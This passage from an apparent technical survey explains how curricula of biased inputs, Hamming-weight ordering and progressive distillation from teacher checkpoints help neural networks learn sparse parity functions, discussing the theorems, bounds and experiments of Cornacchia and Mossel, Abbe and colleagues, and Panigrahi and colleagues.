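More bias makes the first-degree terms easier to learn, but a network can then miss the highest-degree term with little effect on its training error. Suppose a network trained at μ = 0.816 learns every term except z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅, and the sign of its output serves as the prediction. The prediction is wrong only when four or five of the five support bits are −1. This happens on 19% of uniform inputs but only about 0.03% of the biased ones, which is too few for training to correct the error quickly.

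## Two-stage training from biased to uniform inputs, 2023

Biased inputs reveal the support S, but a network trained only on them does not learn to compute the parity on uniform inputs. When Cornacchia and Mossel trained ordinary fully connected networks on heavily biased inputs, the training loss quickly fell to zero, but the networks still made errors on uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore proposed training in two stages, first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They proved that this takes polynomial time for parities of any even degree.

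### Why zero training loss is not enough

Suppose there are 100 input bits and each is +1 with probability p = 39/40, a bias of μ = 0.95. A training input then has 2.5 negative bits on average. A uniform test input averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so nearly all have between 35 and 65. The chance that a training input has 35 or more is below 10⁻²⁹, so in practice training never includes anything like a typical test input.

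The same is true within the support. For a parity of degree 20, about 99.9% of the training inputs have at most three negative bits in S, compared with 0.13% of uniform inputs. A function can therefore fit nearly all the training data and still be wrong on nearly all uniform inputs.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, worked out what the simplest such function looks like. Let s be the number of negative bits in the support. For any r below k, exactly one polynomial of degree at most r agrees with the parity on every input that has at most r negative bits. For r = 3 it is

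f₃ = 1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2) − 8·C(s, 3),

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the s bits.

| Negative support bits, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| f₃ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −15 | −49 | −799 |

From s = 4 onwards, f₃ is always negative, so its sign is right only about half the time on uniform inputs. Its size is also far off. Abbe and colleagues prove that its mean squared error on these inputs exceeds C(k−1, r)², which is about 939,000 for k = 20 and r = 3, while a constant output of zero would have an error of 1.

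When the target depends on only a few of many input bits, a network with a fixed random first layer and suitable neurons provably learns approximately the lowest-degree function that fits its training data. Ordinary networks showed a weaker preference for low-degree functions. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on the full parity of 15 bits, using only inputs with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 negative bits. The lower the limit, the less of the degree-15 term the network learned and the more it relied on low-degree terms.

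A network trained at p = 39/40 would not learn f₃ exactly, because about one training input in 700 has more than three negative support bits and f₃ is badly wrong on those. Fitting these inputs would only raise the number of negative support bits at which the function fails. Malach and colleagues' special model avoided the problem because it contained a module that multiplies bits. As Cornacchia and Mossel point out, a fully connected network has no information that the target is a parity, so there is no reason to expect it to continue the pattern to inputs with more negative support bits.

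### The curriculum and its guarantee

Cornacchia and Mossel define an r-step curriculum by r probabilities, p₁ to p_r, and the times when training switches from one to the next. During stage i, each bit of every training input is independently +1 with probability p_i. The number of stages must not depend on the length of training. The target distribution is uniform throughout.

Their main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer trained in two stages, with p₁ close to 1 and p₂ = 1/2. They prove it for the hinge loss and the covariance loss. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f), where y is the label and f is the network's output. The covariance loss has the same form but uses y and f minus their averages over the current input distribution. In the table below, ε is the permitted loss on uniform inputs, and the exponents ignore logarithmic factors.

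| | Hinge loss | Covariance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | k and d even, k ≤ d/2 | k even, k ≤ d |
| Share of −1 bits at the start | of order 1/d | of order 1/k |
| Hidden neurons | d² | k |
| Batch size | d¹⁰/ε² | d²k³/ε² |
| Steps | d⁶/ε² | k⁴/ε² |
| Total computation for fixed ε | d¹⁹ | d³k⁸ |

The covariance version also works for any other fixed p₁ between 1/2 and 1, at a cost exponential in k.

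These figures describe growth rates and would not predict how much computation a real run needs. With d = 100 and k = 20, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible supports. The covariance bound, d³k⁸, is about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. However, the condition in the full proof requires a batch of about d²k⁶ rather than d²k³, which raises the total to 2 × 10²⁰ and removes most of the advantage. The hinge bound is 10³⁸, which exceeds the total number of subsets of 100 bits. The advantage appears when d is large and k grows with it, because the number of supports then outgrows every polynomial.

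Cornacchia and Mossel note that their proofs still hold when gradients are bounded and noisy, as in Abbe and Sandon's lower bound. The same kind of algorithm therefore needs d^Ω(k) computation on uniform inputs alone, but only polynomial computation if it trains on biased inputs first.

### How the proof works

In the proof, the biased stage is a single gradient step that changes only the hidden layer. The uniform stage then trains only the output layer.

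For the covariance loss, every hidden neuron starts with input weights of zero and a positive offset (the constant added to its weighted sum), so every ReLU neuron is active on every input. In a network of N neurons, the gradient for the weight on bit x_i is therefore the covariance of x_i with the label, divided by −16N.

Cornacchia and Mossel set the learning rate to 16N / (k(μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1))), so one step takes the weights on S to 1/k and leaves the others at zero. Sampling error shifts all the weights, but the large batch keeps these shifts small enough to ignore.

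The output of each neuron now depends only on s. The neurons differ in their offsets, drawn at random from k + 1 values, so they switch off at different values of s. A suitable weighted sum of them equals the parity. For k = 4, with R standing for the ReLU function, the sum is

4R(1−s) − 4R(2−s) + 4R(3−s) − 3R(4−s) + R(5−s).

At s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. For instance, at s = 2 the first two terms are zero and the others add up to 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. A similar sum works for odd k, so an even degree does not seem essential here.

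The uniform stage has to find these output weights. Because the hidden layer no longer changes, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A standard theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε within 64k³N/ε² steps. For k = 20, 160 neurons and ε = 0.1, that is about 8 billion steps.

The hinge loss requires a different construction because it does not subtract the averages. The gradient is then proportional to μ^(k−1) for bits in S and to μ^(k+1) for the others, so all the weights move. Cornacchia and Mossel choose μ² = 1 − 1/(2(d−k)), which makes the weights after the step 1 on S and just below 1 elsewhere. A neuron's weighted sum then encodes both the total number of negative bits and the number outside S. Each negative bit lowers the sum by about 2, and each one outside S adds back 1/(d−k), for a total of at most 1. With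 about d² neurons whose offsets are finely spaced, the network can compute both counts, and their difference is s.

With d = 100 and k = 20, this choice makes μ about 0.997. More than 85% of the inputs in the biased stage then have no negative bits, which is partly why the batch has to be so large. The neurons also use a ramp activation instead of ReLU. The ramp rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

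### Experiments with ordinary networks

In experiments much closer to normal practice, Cornacchia and Mossel trained standard ReLU networks by SGD on squared error. Their main test used a parity of degree 20 on 100 bits, a network with 100 hidden neurons, and batches of 1,024 inputs. They trained on biased inputs until the loss converged, then switched to uniform ones.

Starting from p₁ = 39/40, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the biased stage and dropped quickly to zero after the switch to uniform inputs. Without a curriculum, the same network did no better than chance after 25,000 epochs. Barak and colleagues had seen a similar plateau and sudden drop when training on uniform inputs alone. In the two-stage runs, however, the trainer decides when the plateau ends by choosing when to switch.

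Cornacchia and Mossel also tried changing p linearly from its starting value to 1/2. The error on uniform inputs fell slowly to zero with no plateau. This fits the explanation for why training only on biased inputs fails, since each small change in p introduces inputs with slightly more negative bits.

Training time depends heavily on the starting bias, p₁. For a parity of degree 10 on 100 bits, Cornacchia and Mossel tested values of p₁ from 0.001 to 0.999, with ten runs for each. Training was fastest when p₁ was near 0 or 1, but took more than 100,000 steps near 1/2 and at the extremes, 0.001 and 0.999.

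The covariance formula explains this pattern. For k = 10, the covariance between a support bit and the label peaks at 0.074 when p = 0.95. It is about 0.0000005 at p = 0.6 and 0.004 at p = 0.999. At p = 0.999, 99% of the labels are also +1, so a network that always outputs +1 is nearly perfect on the training data. Values of p near 0 work as well as values near 1 because flipping every bit leaves a parity of even degree unchanged.

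The length of the uniform stage varied only modestly with p₁. The biased stage therefore accounts for most of the difference between starting points, as expected if that stage finds the support. In further runs with degrees from 5 to 10 and between 25 and 100 input bits, total training time grew roughly polynomially. That range is too small to test the theorem's claim about large k.

### Targets that defeat a fixed number of stages

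Two-stage training works because the parity that the network learns about on biased inputs is the same one it needs on uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets for which this is false. In a Hamming mixture, the label is the parity over one set, S, when the Hamming weight of the input is at or above a threshold, and the parity over a disjoint set, V, when it is below. (Cornacchia and Mossel count the +1 bits, so their own definition is the mirror image.)

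With 100 bits and a threshold of 75, if training starts at p₁ = 0.1, the inputs average 90 negative bits, with a standard deviation of 3. Uniform inputs average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is five standard deviations from both averages, so practically all labels come from S in the biased stage and from V in the uniform stage. The network finds S in the biased stage, but then has to learn V from uniform inputs alone.

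The proof compares this run with a second run that uses a randomly chosen set W in place of S in the biased stage and V throughout the uniform stage. When W equals S, the two runs differ only on inputs that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, which are exponentially rare, so the gradient noise hides their effect. The network also treats all input positions alike at the start, so it is equally able to learn V after a biased stage with any W that does not overlap V. Averaging over W therefore reduces the problem to one covered by Abbe and Sandon's bound for uniform inputs.

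For noisy gradient descent with gradient range A, noise σ, T steps and P weights, the final correlation with the target on uniform inputs is at most about

(A·T·√P / σ) · (d^(−k_V/2) + e^(−δ²d)) + 2k_S·k_V/d.

Here k_S and k_V are the sizes of the two sets, and δ·d is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the two average weights. If k_V grows with d but more slowly than √d, and everything else is polynomial, the correlation tends to zero. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth. It guarantees little for d = 100, since the last term is 0.5 when both sets have five bits. That term disappears if S lies in the first half of the positions and V in the second.

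Cornacchia and Mossel state the result for any bounded number of stages. They place the threshold between d/2 and the average weights of all the earlier stages, so that the parity over V does not appear in any of them. This works if those averages all lie on the same side of d/2. A schedule that runs from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 and then to 1/2 has one average on each side, so no single threshold can separate uniform inputs from both earlier stages. The argument as given does not seem to cover this case. A target with two thresholds that uses V only for weights in a band around d/2 would cover it.

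They conjecture, without proof, that a gradual schedule can learn every Hamming mixture in polynomial time, because its inputs pass through all the weights and leave no gap that could contain a threshold. The covariance formula gives some reason for doubt when V is large. In the example, once the average weight has fallen below 75, the bias is at most 0.5 in size. For a set V of 20 bits, each bit's covariance with the label is then at most 0.0000014. A gradual schedule could avoid this by starting from inputs that are mostly +1, where the label comes from V from the beginning, but this would not help with a target that has a threshold on each side.

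### Adding negative bits step by step

Abbe, Bengio and their co-authors developed a related method at the same time and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Their degree curriculum sorts training examples by Hamming weight. Let B_r, the Hamming ball of radius r, be the set of all inputs with at most r negative bits. The trainer picks an increasing list of radii that ends at d. The network trains on the examples in the smallest ball until its loss falls below a set level, then on those in the next ball, and so on.

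The polynomials f_r show why this could work. Moving from f₃ to f₄ adds the term 16·C(s, 4), which is zero whenever s is 3 or less. In general, each step adds terms one degree higher, which are zero on all inputs from earlier stages. If the network learns the lowest-degree function that fits, each stage adds to what it has learned without undoing any of it. Abbe and colleagues compare this to learning a staircase function. Here the order of the data creates the staircase, and the target remains a single parity.

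Abbe and colleagues tested the method on full parities of 16 and 30 bits. The radii were 4, 8, 12 and 16 for 16 bits, and every whole number from 1 to 30 for 30 bits. Training moved to the next radius once the loss fell below 0.001. The network had four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 neurons. The comparison runs used the same network, examples and learning rate, but did not order the examples. Abbe and colleagues had chosen the learning rate to suit these unordered runs.

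The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed for both parities. For 30 bits, the network failed without the curriculum even with 100,000 examples, but succeeded with fewer when trained with it. These results are experimental, with no theorem about the curriculum. They also differ from Cornacchia and Mossel's main experiment because every bit is relevant in a full parity, so there is no support to find and the only difficulty is computing the product.

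The examples came from the uniform distribution, so the small balls were nearly empty. For 16 bits, about 4% of uniform inputs have at most four negative bits. For 30 bits, about 0.016% have at most five, and finding one input with at most one negative bit would take tens of millions of examples on average. The first few of the 30 stages therefore had almost no data. Abbe and colleagues expect the method to do better if the trainer can request inputs from each ball directly.

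*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) later used a curriculum for full parity in which, in phase k, the first k bits are uniform and the others are fixed at +1, so the label is the product of the first k bits. The model also produces intermediate vectors, with one more added in each phase. The new vector can hold the previous phase's answer, so the model only has to multiply that answer by one more bit. In tests on parities over a subset of the bits, the method did substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data, so some of the gain seems to come from storing intermediate results, not just from the order of the inputs.

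### What two-stage training requires

Cornacchia and Mossel's method needs labelled examples from distributions that the trainer chooses. Unlike Daniely and Malach's construction, it does not require the trainer to know S. But with the same access, the trainer could find S more efficiently without a network, by measuring the covariance of each bit with the label on the biased inputs. The result therefore helps show what gradient descent can do, but it does not offer a better way to learn parities.

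The single large gradient step is the least realistic part of the proof. For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the learning rate for the covariance loss is about 22 times the number of neurons, or roughly 3,500 for 160 neurons. Most of that offsets the very small initial output weights of 1/(16N). But at a fixed bias of μ = 0.5, the rate would be more than 500,000 times the number of neurons. The trainer also has to know k and μ to set the learning rate correctly. In a paper later in 2023, Abbe and colleagues proved a result with bounded learning rates and many small steps. The experiments did not depend on the special starting weights or the unusual loss, so the method probably doesn't need all of the proof's assumptions.

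Real data is harder to work with, because its bits or pixels are seldom independent and the trainer can't simply choose their bias. Cornacchia and Mossel suggest finding a substitute for bias, such as the variance of pixel values within an image. A stop sign should be easier to find against a plain background than a busy one, so images with low variance could come first. They did not test this, and they left open the more common situation, in which the trainer has one fixed dataset and can choose only the order of the examples.

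## Whether the order of a fixed dataset matters, 2023

Cornacchia and Mossel compared a staged curriculum of biased and then uniform inputs with training only on uniform ones. The gain could therefore have come from having some biased inputs, whatever their order. In a 2023 paper on mixed inputs, Abbe and colleagues, including Cornacchia, isolated the effect of order by using the same dataset in both runs, once with the biased examples first and once shuffled. They proved that noisy gradient descent can need more steps on the shuffled data. To their knowledge, this was the first rigorous result of its kind.

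### One dataset in two orders

With probability ρ, an input is biased, meaning that its bits are independent with mean μ. Otherwise it is uniform. Malach and colleagues had used a mixture of the same form. Every label is the parity of the same k bits. In standard training, every batch is drawn at random from the whole dataset. In curriculum training, batches contain only biased examples for the first T₁ steps and then come from the whole dataset. The target distribution is the mixture in both cases.

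The dataset doesn't record which inputs are biased, but Hamming weight distinguishes them from uniform ones. Uniform inputs have d/2 negative bits on average, and biased inputs have (1−μ)d/2. The curriculum selects every input whose weight is below (1/2 − μ/4)d, halfway between the two averages. With d = 100 and μ = 0.98, biased inputs average one negative bit, the cutoff is 25.5, and fewer than one uniform input in three million falls below it.

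The cutoff works less well at lower bias. At μ = 0.5 it is 37.5, and about 0.6% of uniform inputs fall below it. If only 1% of the dataset is biased, those uniform inputs make up more than a third of the selection. Abbe and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ, the selection becomes exact with high probability as d grows, provided the dataset is not exponentially large in d. Selecting from 10 million inputs of 100 bits took them less than a second on average.

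This selection uses neither the labels nor the support S. In their preprint, Abbe and colleagues contrast it with an earlier theoretical model by Luca Saglietti and others, in which easy examples have little variation in the irrelevant features. A trainer would have to know the target to pick those out. Abbe and colleagues also compare Hamming weight to text length, which other researchers had used to order training sentences. A +1 bit leaves a product unchanged, so only the −1 bits add to the work of computing a parity.

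### Why shuffling hides the biased examples

Bits in S can be distinguished from other bits by their larger average product with the label. On biased inputs the difference is L = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), the covariance from the earlier sections. On the shuffled mixture it is only ρL, because the uniform inputs contribute nothing to the difference, though they do add random error.

For k = 5 and μ = 0.98, L is 0.037, so finding S takes roughly 1/L², or 750, biased examples. If 1% of the dataset is biased, the trainer needs 75,000 examples to collect that many. In the shuffled data the signal is only 0.00037, so finding S takes roughly 7.5 million examples. The number of examples needed therefore grows as 1/ρ with sorting and as 1/ρ² without it, up to the point where learning from the uniform inputs alone takes fewer examples. When 1% of the data is biased, more than half of the shuffled batches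 of 64 also contain no biased input.

A learner could sort the data implicitly, for example by using a statistical query that averages only over inputs of low Hamming weight and counts all others as zero. This removes the random error caused by the uniform inputs, but the answer is still of order ρ because only a share ρ of the data contributes to it. If precision is limited to something coarser than ρ, the learner can't detect the answer. A lower bound can therefore cover every fully connected architecture, including networks that could in principle learn to ignore the uniform inputs.

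### The guarantee with biased examples first

The positive theorem assumes that k and μ are constants and that ρ is at most about 1/√d. With the curriculum, a network with one hidden layer of at least k + 1 ReLU neurons learns any parity of degree k to accuracy 1 − ε in about d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds with high probability for any batch size, both for plain SGD and for noisy gradient descent with noise at most of order 1/d.

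The theorem uses a version of the covariance loss. For a label y, an average label ȳ and an output f, the loss is

max(0, (1 − yȳ)(1 − yf)).

The covariance loss is the hinge loss multiplied by 1 − yȳ, where ȳ is the average label, which gives more weight to the rarer label. With k = 5 and μ = 0.98, the average label on biased inputs is 0.90, and only 4.8% of the labels are −1. Each example with label −1 gets a weight of 1.90 and each of the others 0.10, so the two labels have equal total weight. When the labels are balanced, the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. Unlike Cornacchia and Mossel's version, it does not subtract the network's average output. If |ȳ| is below 1 − δ, a covariance loss below ε guarantees an error rate below ε/δ.

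As in Cornacchia and Mossel's proof, the hidden weights start at zero, and the expected gradient for each is proportional to the covariance between its bit and the label. Each step on biased data therefore raises the weights on S by an average of γκL, where γ is the learning rate and κ the size of the output weights. The other weights barely change on average. The trainer estimates ȳ before training from a separate batch of biased examples, which leaves a small error that the proof has to control.

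Random variation between batches also moves the weights. After T steps, the pushes on a support weight add up to about γκLT, while the random movements partly cancel and reach only about γκ√T. The support weights have to move a fixed distance Δ, at which the algorithm caps them. The random movement of each irrelevant weight has to stay below about 1/√d, because d such errors together shift a neuron's weighted sum by about √d times as much as one does. The ratio of push to random movement is L√T and has to reach about √d, so T has to be about d/L², which matches the theorem's figure for the biased stage up to logarithms.

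The number of steps depends on the degree k through L, and a bias that rises with k again avoids exponential growth. Abbe and colleagues remark that setting μ = 1 − 1/k bounds L independently of k, but the formula then gives L as about 0.74/k, so the number of steps still grows, though only as k².

Once the weights on S are near Δ and the rest are near zero, the algorithm changes the neurons' offsets to k + 1 evenly spaced values and trains only the output layer on the whole dataset, which is again a convex problem. Small errors in the irrelevant weights tend to cancel on uniform inputs, but they can add up on inputs where nearly every bit is +1, so the proof needs the limit on ρ at this stage to keep such inputs rare.

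This is much closer to ordinary training than Cornacchia and Mossel's single very large step. The learning rate stays bounded, and for batches of fixed size the number of examples needed grows as d/ρ, where the one-step argument would give d²/ρ. But the layers are still trained one at a time, and the offsets are set by hand. Abbe and colleagues believe more technical work could remove the restrictions on the offsets.

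They also prove a result for the ordinary hinge loss, but it again uses one large step on the biased examples, and its growth rates are the same as those in Cornacchia and Mossel's hinge-loss theorem. The result requires a large batch size and very low noise, and under those conditions the lower bound for shuffled training is too weak to prove a separation.

### The lower bound for shuffled data

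The lower bound applies to fully connected networks of any depth, with any loss that is differentiable almost everywhere and any learning rates. The starting weights must treat all input positions alike, and ρ must tend to zero as d grows. After T steps of noisy gradient descent on shuffled batches of B examples, accuracy on the mixture is at most

1/2 + (TPA/τ) · (1/C(d, k) + c·ρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B)^(1/2).

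P is the number of weights, A is the gradient range, and τ is the size of the added noise. C(d, k) is the number of possible supports, and c depends only on k. The factor in front grows with the number of steps and weights, because the labels can influence the network at each step and through each weight. It shrinks as the noise increases.

| Term in the second bracket | Source |
|---|---|
| 1/C(d, k) | the chance that two randomly drawn supports are the same |
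| c·ρ²μ^(4k) | the correlation between different parities on the biased inputs |
| 1/B | the random error in a batch of B examples |

The middle term comes from the cross-predictability of Abbe and Sandon, the average squared correlation between two random parities. When d is large, two random supports rarely share a bit, so the product of the two parities usually depends on 2k bits. Its average is zero on uniform inputs and μ^(2k) on biased ones, so its average on the mixture is ρμ^(2k). Squaring this gives ρ²μ^(4k). Without biased inputs, the term disappears, leaving the barrier for uniform inputs.

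Abbe and colleagues compare this bound with the curriculum for a network with about d weights, a gradient range of about √d, noise of order 1/d and batches of at least 1/ρ² examples. For T = d, the factor TPA/τ is about d^3.5. If ρ is about d^(−3.5−δ) for some δ > 0, the biased examples can raise accuracy by only about d^(−δ). Shuffled training therefore needs about d^(1+δ) steps, while the curriculum needs about d under the same conditions. The preprint gave the threshold as d^(−3−δ) because it assumed a gradient range that does not grow with d.

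The theorem is stated for k of at least 6, which seems slightly too low. The term 1/C(d, k) contributes about d^(3.5−k/2) to the accuracy bound, which shrinks as d grows only if k is above 7. For this contribution to be as small as d^(−δ), k must be at least 7 + 2δ. With k = 8, δ can therefore be at most 0.5, which means about d^1.5 steps without the curriculum. The contrast between d and d² steps that Abbe and colleagues give in their introduction requires k to be at least 9 and ρ to be below d^(−4.5).

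The added noise explains the difference between the two runs. In the curriculum's network, the push on a support weight in the biased stage is of order 1/d, about the same size as the noise, so about d steps are enough to average the noise out. In a shuffled batch, the push is smaller by a factor of ρ, so noisy gradient descent cannot recover it in the same number of steps, even with a batch large enough to measure it accurately.

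The proof does not cover shuffled training by plain SGD, and it counts steps rather than examples or computation. With d = 100 and ρ = d^(−3.5), one example in ten million is biased, and the lower bound requires batches of 10¹⁴ examples. The curriculum needs on the order of dB/ρ examples, which is 10²³ at that batch size. There are only 186 billion possible supports of degree 8, so checking them one by one would take far less computation. With batches of fixed size, the curriculum needs only about a billion examples, again ignoring constants, but the lower bound then no longer rules out shuffled training doing equally well.

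These restrictions are typical of the area. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) observes that earlier proofs of a benefit from curricula relied on tailored data, special architectures, or unusual training methods, such as adding noise and training each layer separately. The theorem on mixed inputs uses both of these methods. It shows that order alone can change the number of steps, but the gap it proves is modest and holds only when biased examples are extremely rare.

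### Experiments with ordinary training

The experiments used much larger shares of biased data, from 0.01% to 50%. Abbe and colleagues trained the same four-hidden-layer network as in the degree-curriculum experiments, using SGD on squared error with batches of 64. They trained all layers together and added no noise to the gradients. The main target was a parity of degree 5 on 100 bits, with μ = 0.98 and ten random seeds per setting. The lower bound does not apply to any of these runs because the degree is below 8 and ρ is far above d^(−3.5).

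The experiments used fixed datasets of between 10,000 and a million examples to measure how many each method needs. The curriculum runs trained on only the low-weight inputs until the loss fell below 0.01, then on the full dataset. Both methods needed fewer examples as ρ increased. Of the five values tested, the curriculum's advantage was largest at ρ = 0.01 and shrank on either side.

The two ways of finding S explain why the advantage peaks at intermediate ρ. At ρ = 0.0001, even a million examples include only about 100 biased ones. These have one negative bit each on average, so each of the 100 positions is negative only about once among them. Standard training needed about a million examples when ρ was small, which is also enough to learn this parity from uniform inputs alone. The advantage is therefore smaller at very low ρ, because neither method gets much from the biased examples,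 and at high ρ, because both do.

Standard training became harder as the degree rose, but the degree made little difference to curriculum training. At ρ = 0.01, curriculum training succeeded on parities of degree 5, 7 and 10 with 100,000 examples, of which about 1,000 were biased. This fits the covariance formula, since at μ = 0.98, L falls only from 0.037 at degree 5 to 0.033 at degree 10.

In a separate experiment, Abbe and colleagues counted training steps using fresh examples in every batch. The number of steps with the curriculum did not change with ρ, while standard training took longer as ρ fell. This comparison is less controlled than the one with fixed datasets because the biased stage drew examples directly from the biased distribution, so the curriculum runs could train on many more biased examples than the shuffled runs. If a trainer had to select biased examples from the mixture,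 filling one batch of 64 at ρ = 0.001 would require going through about 64,000 examples. The amount of data needed would therefore grow as 1/ρ, even though the number of steps stays constant.

At ρ = 0.5 the curriculum increased the number of steps. A shuffled batch of 64 already contains about 32 biased inputs at this ρ, so a separate biased stage probably adds little information about S and delays training on the uniform inputs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) tested a parity curriculum that a single mixture could replace.

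In the experiments that counted training steps, the curriculum helped at moderate and high bias but not at μ = 0.02, where the biased inputs are nearly uniform. In those with fixed datasets, it clearly reduced the number of examples needed at μ = 0.9 and 0.98, but the gain faded at lower bias. A weaker covariance cannot explain why it faded at μ = 0.5, since L is 0.047 there, higher than at 0.98. Selecting inputs by Hamming weight may be partly responsible, because it lets in many uniform inputs at that bias. The step-count experiments avoided this problem by drawing biased inputs directly.

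Similar patterns appeared in a network with a single hidden layer of 65,536 neurons, trained on a parity of degree 7 with squared, hinge and covariance losses. The advantage was smaller but still significant for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) also reports that a curriculum helps Transformers learn parities. With 80,000 training examples, a 90/10 split did best among the three schedules tested.

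### Targets with several terms

Abbe and colleagues also tried three targets that are sums of two parities, again with 100 bits and μ = 0.98.

| Target | Benefit of the curriculum |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | fewer examples and fewer steps |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁ | only in learning the five-bit term |
| ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | almost none |

For the target with two separate groups of bits, they counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.26. A network that has learned only the five-bit term has a loss of about 0.25, the mean square of the missing six-bit term. Networks trained with the curriculum reached this point in fewer steps, but the curriculum did not help as much with the six-bit term.

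Abbe and colleagues conclude that their curriculum mainly helps the network learn the term of lowest degree. If the second term adds only x₆ to bits the network has already found, the network can then learn that term easily, as on a staircase. In the last target, the lowest-degree term is a pair of bits, which is fairly easy to learn even from uniform inputs, so the curriculum can't speed up learning much there, and the remaining term still adds four new bits.

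In the target with separate groups, the biased stage carries information about all eleven relevant bits, so failure to detect them is not an obvious explanation. On biased inputs, x₆ has a covariance of about 0.018 with the target, which is half the value for x₁ but well above zero. Keeping the two groups apart may be harder. If the theorem's biased stage ran long enough on this target, all eleven weights would reach the same cap, and every neuron would then respond only to the total number of negative bits among the eleven. No combination of such neurons can distinguish a single negative bit among the first five, which makes the target −0.5, from one among the other six, which makes it +0.5.

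The same problem arises for the other two targets, so the proof does not extend to any of the three. Ordinary networks can still correct their hidden weights in the later stage, which is presumably easier when only one bit is out of place. Abbe and colleagues suggest adding stages of gradually increasing Hamming weight, or choosing examples according to the network's progress, but they did not test either idea on these targets. Three functions at one level of bias are weak evidence about targets in general, but they show that starting with biased examples can speed up the first part of learning without making the rest easier.

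## Teacher checkpoints and intermediate steps as easier training data, 2022 to 2025

All the methods described so far make parities easier to learn by changing which inputs the network sees. A trainer can also keep the inputs uniform and change what the network learns to output. The network can copy another network that has only partly learned the parity, or it can learn the parity as a series of small products.

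A half-trained network's outputs and the intermediate products of a parity both contain information about the support S, so a person, a program or another network must already have that information to supply them. In contrast, a trainer can bias the inputs without knowing S, provided something can label them.

### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In standard "one-shot" distillation, the student copies a teacher that has finished training. In progressive distillation, the student first copies checkpoints, versions of the teacher saved during its training. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum*, used sparse parities to explain why this can be faster.

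A fully trained teacher doesn't help a student find S, because its outputs are the same as the labels, which are uncorrelated with each individual bit under uniform inputs. A partly trained teacher can help, because its errors can make its outputs correlate with the bits in S. For example, suppose S has three bits and the teacher currently outputs the opposite of their majority vote. This output matches the parity on six of the eight combinations and fails only when all three bits agree. Its average product with each bit in S is −1/2, and with any other bit it is zero. A student copying this teacher can therefore find S one bit at a time, as it could from biased inputs.

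Real teachers pass through a similar state. Because of the Fourier gap described earlier, the teacher's neurons come to depend mainly on the bits in S before the output layer learns to combine them into a parity. For a network with one hidden layer, Panigrahi and colleagues derive that the partly trained teacher's output has a correlation of order 1/k with each bit in S and at most order 1/(kd) with any other bit. Once the teacher's loss has fallen to ε, its output has a correlation of at most about ε with any single bit.

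One step of this proof seems to need repair. It assumes that training pushes every neuron's weight on a given bit in the same direction. With random starting signs, the directions vary, so the neurons' contributions partly cancel. For a teacher with m neurons, the correlation would then be closer to 1/(k√m). That still doesn't depend on d, so the comparison with one-shot distillation should still hold.

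The comparison is as follows. A student with about 2^k neurons trains on one intermediate checkpoint and then on the final teacher. Ignoring logarithms, it reaches a loss of ε with about

k² + 2^k · k⁴ · d² / ε²

examples. The first term is the cost of finding S, and the second is the cost of learning to compute the product. If the student uses only a final teacher with a loss of order d^(−c), it needs at least about d^min(2c, k−1) examples. The 2c appears because a slightly imperfect teacher may still have correlations of size d^(−c) with the support bits, which a student could detect from d^(2c) examples. For large d, the theorem therefore favours progressive distillation only if k is at least 4 and the final teacher's loss is well below 1/d.

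The growth rates are a poor guide at moderate sizes. With d = 100, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, the progressive bound is about 8 × 10¹⁰ examples, more than the 10¹⁰ given by d^(k−1). Distillation makes learning easier for the student, but the teacher must first learn from uniform inputs, which takes at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples in this analysis.

In experiments at this size, the student did learn much faster. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden neurons and students with 100, using SGD on one fresh example at a time. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for almost 10 million steps and then rose quickly. They took checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of this rise, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Each student learned from one checkpoint for a million steps and then from the final teacher. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint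 reached perfect accuracy, within roughly two million steps in total. The middle checkpoint's outputs correlated clearly with the six support bits and hardly at all with the other 94.

The experiment converted the teacher's outputs into nearly definite +1 or −1 answers, so this result can't be explained by the degrees of confidence that often help distillation work. Correlation with single support bits doesn't fully explain it either. One teacher, trained at a higher learning rate, was not clearly more correlated with single support bits than with other bits, but its correlations with pairs and triples of support bits did stand out, and its middle checkpoint still helped. In a Transformer teacher, the correlations with support bits rose a second time later in training, but a checkpoint from that second peak gave no speed-up.

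### Checkpoints in language training

Language has no hidden support, so Panigrahi and colleagues instead used the teacher's reliance on nearby words as a sign of easy material. They first trained BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words, on strings generated by an artificial grammar. The teacher had 32 attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which other positions to use, and the student had 8.

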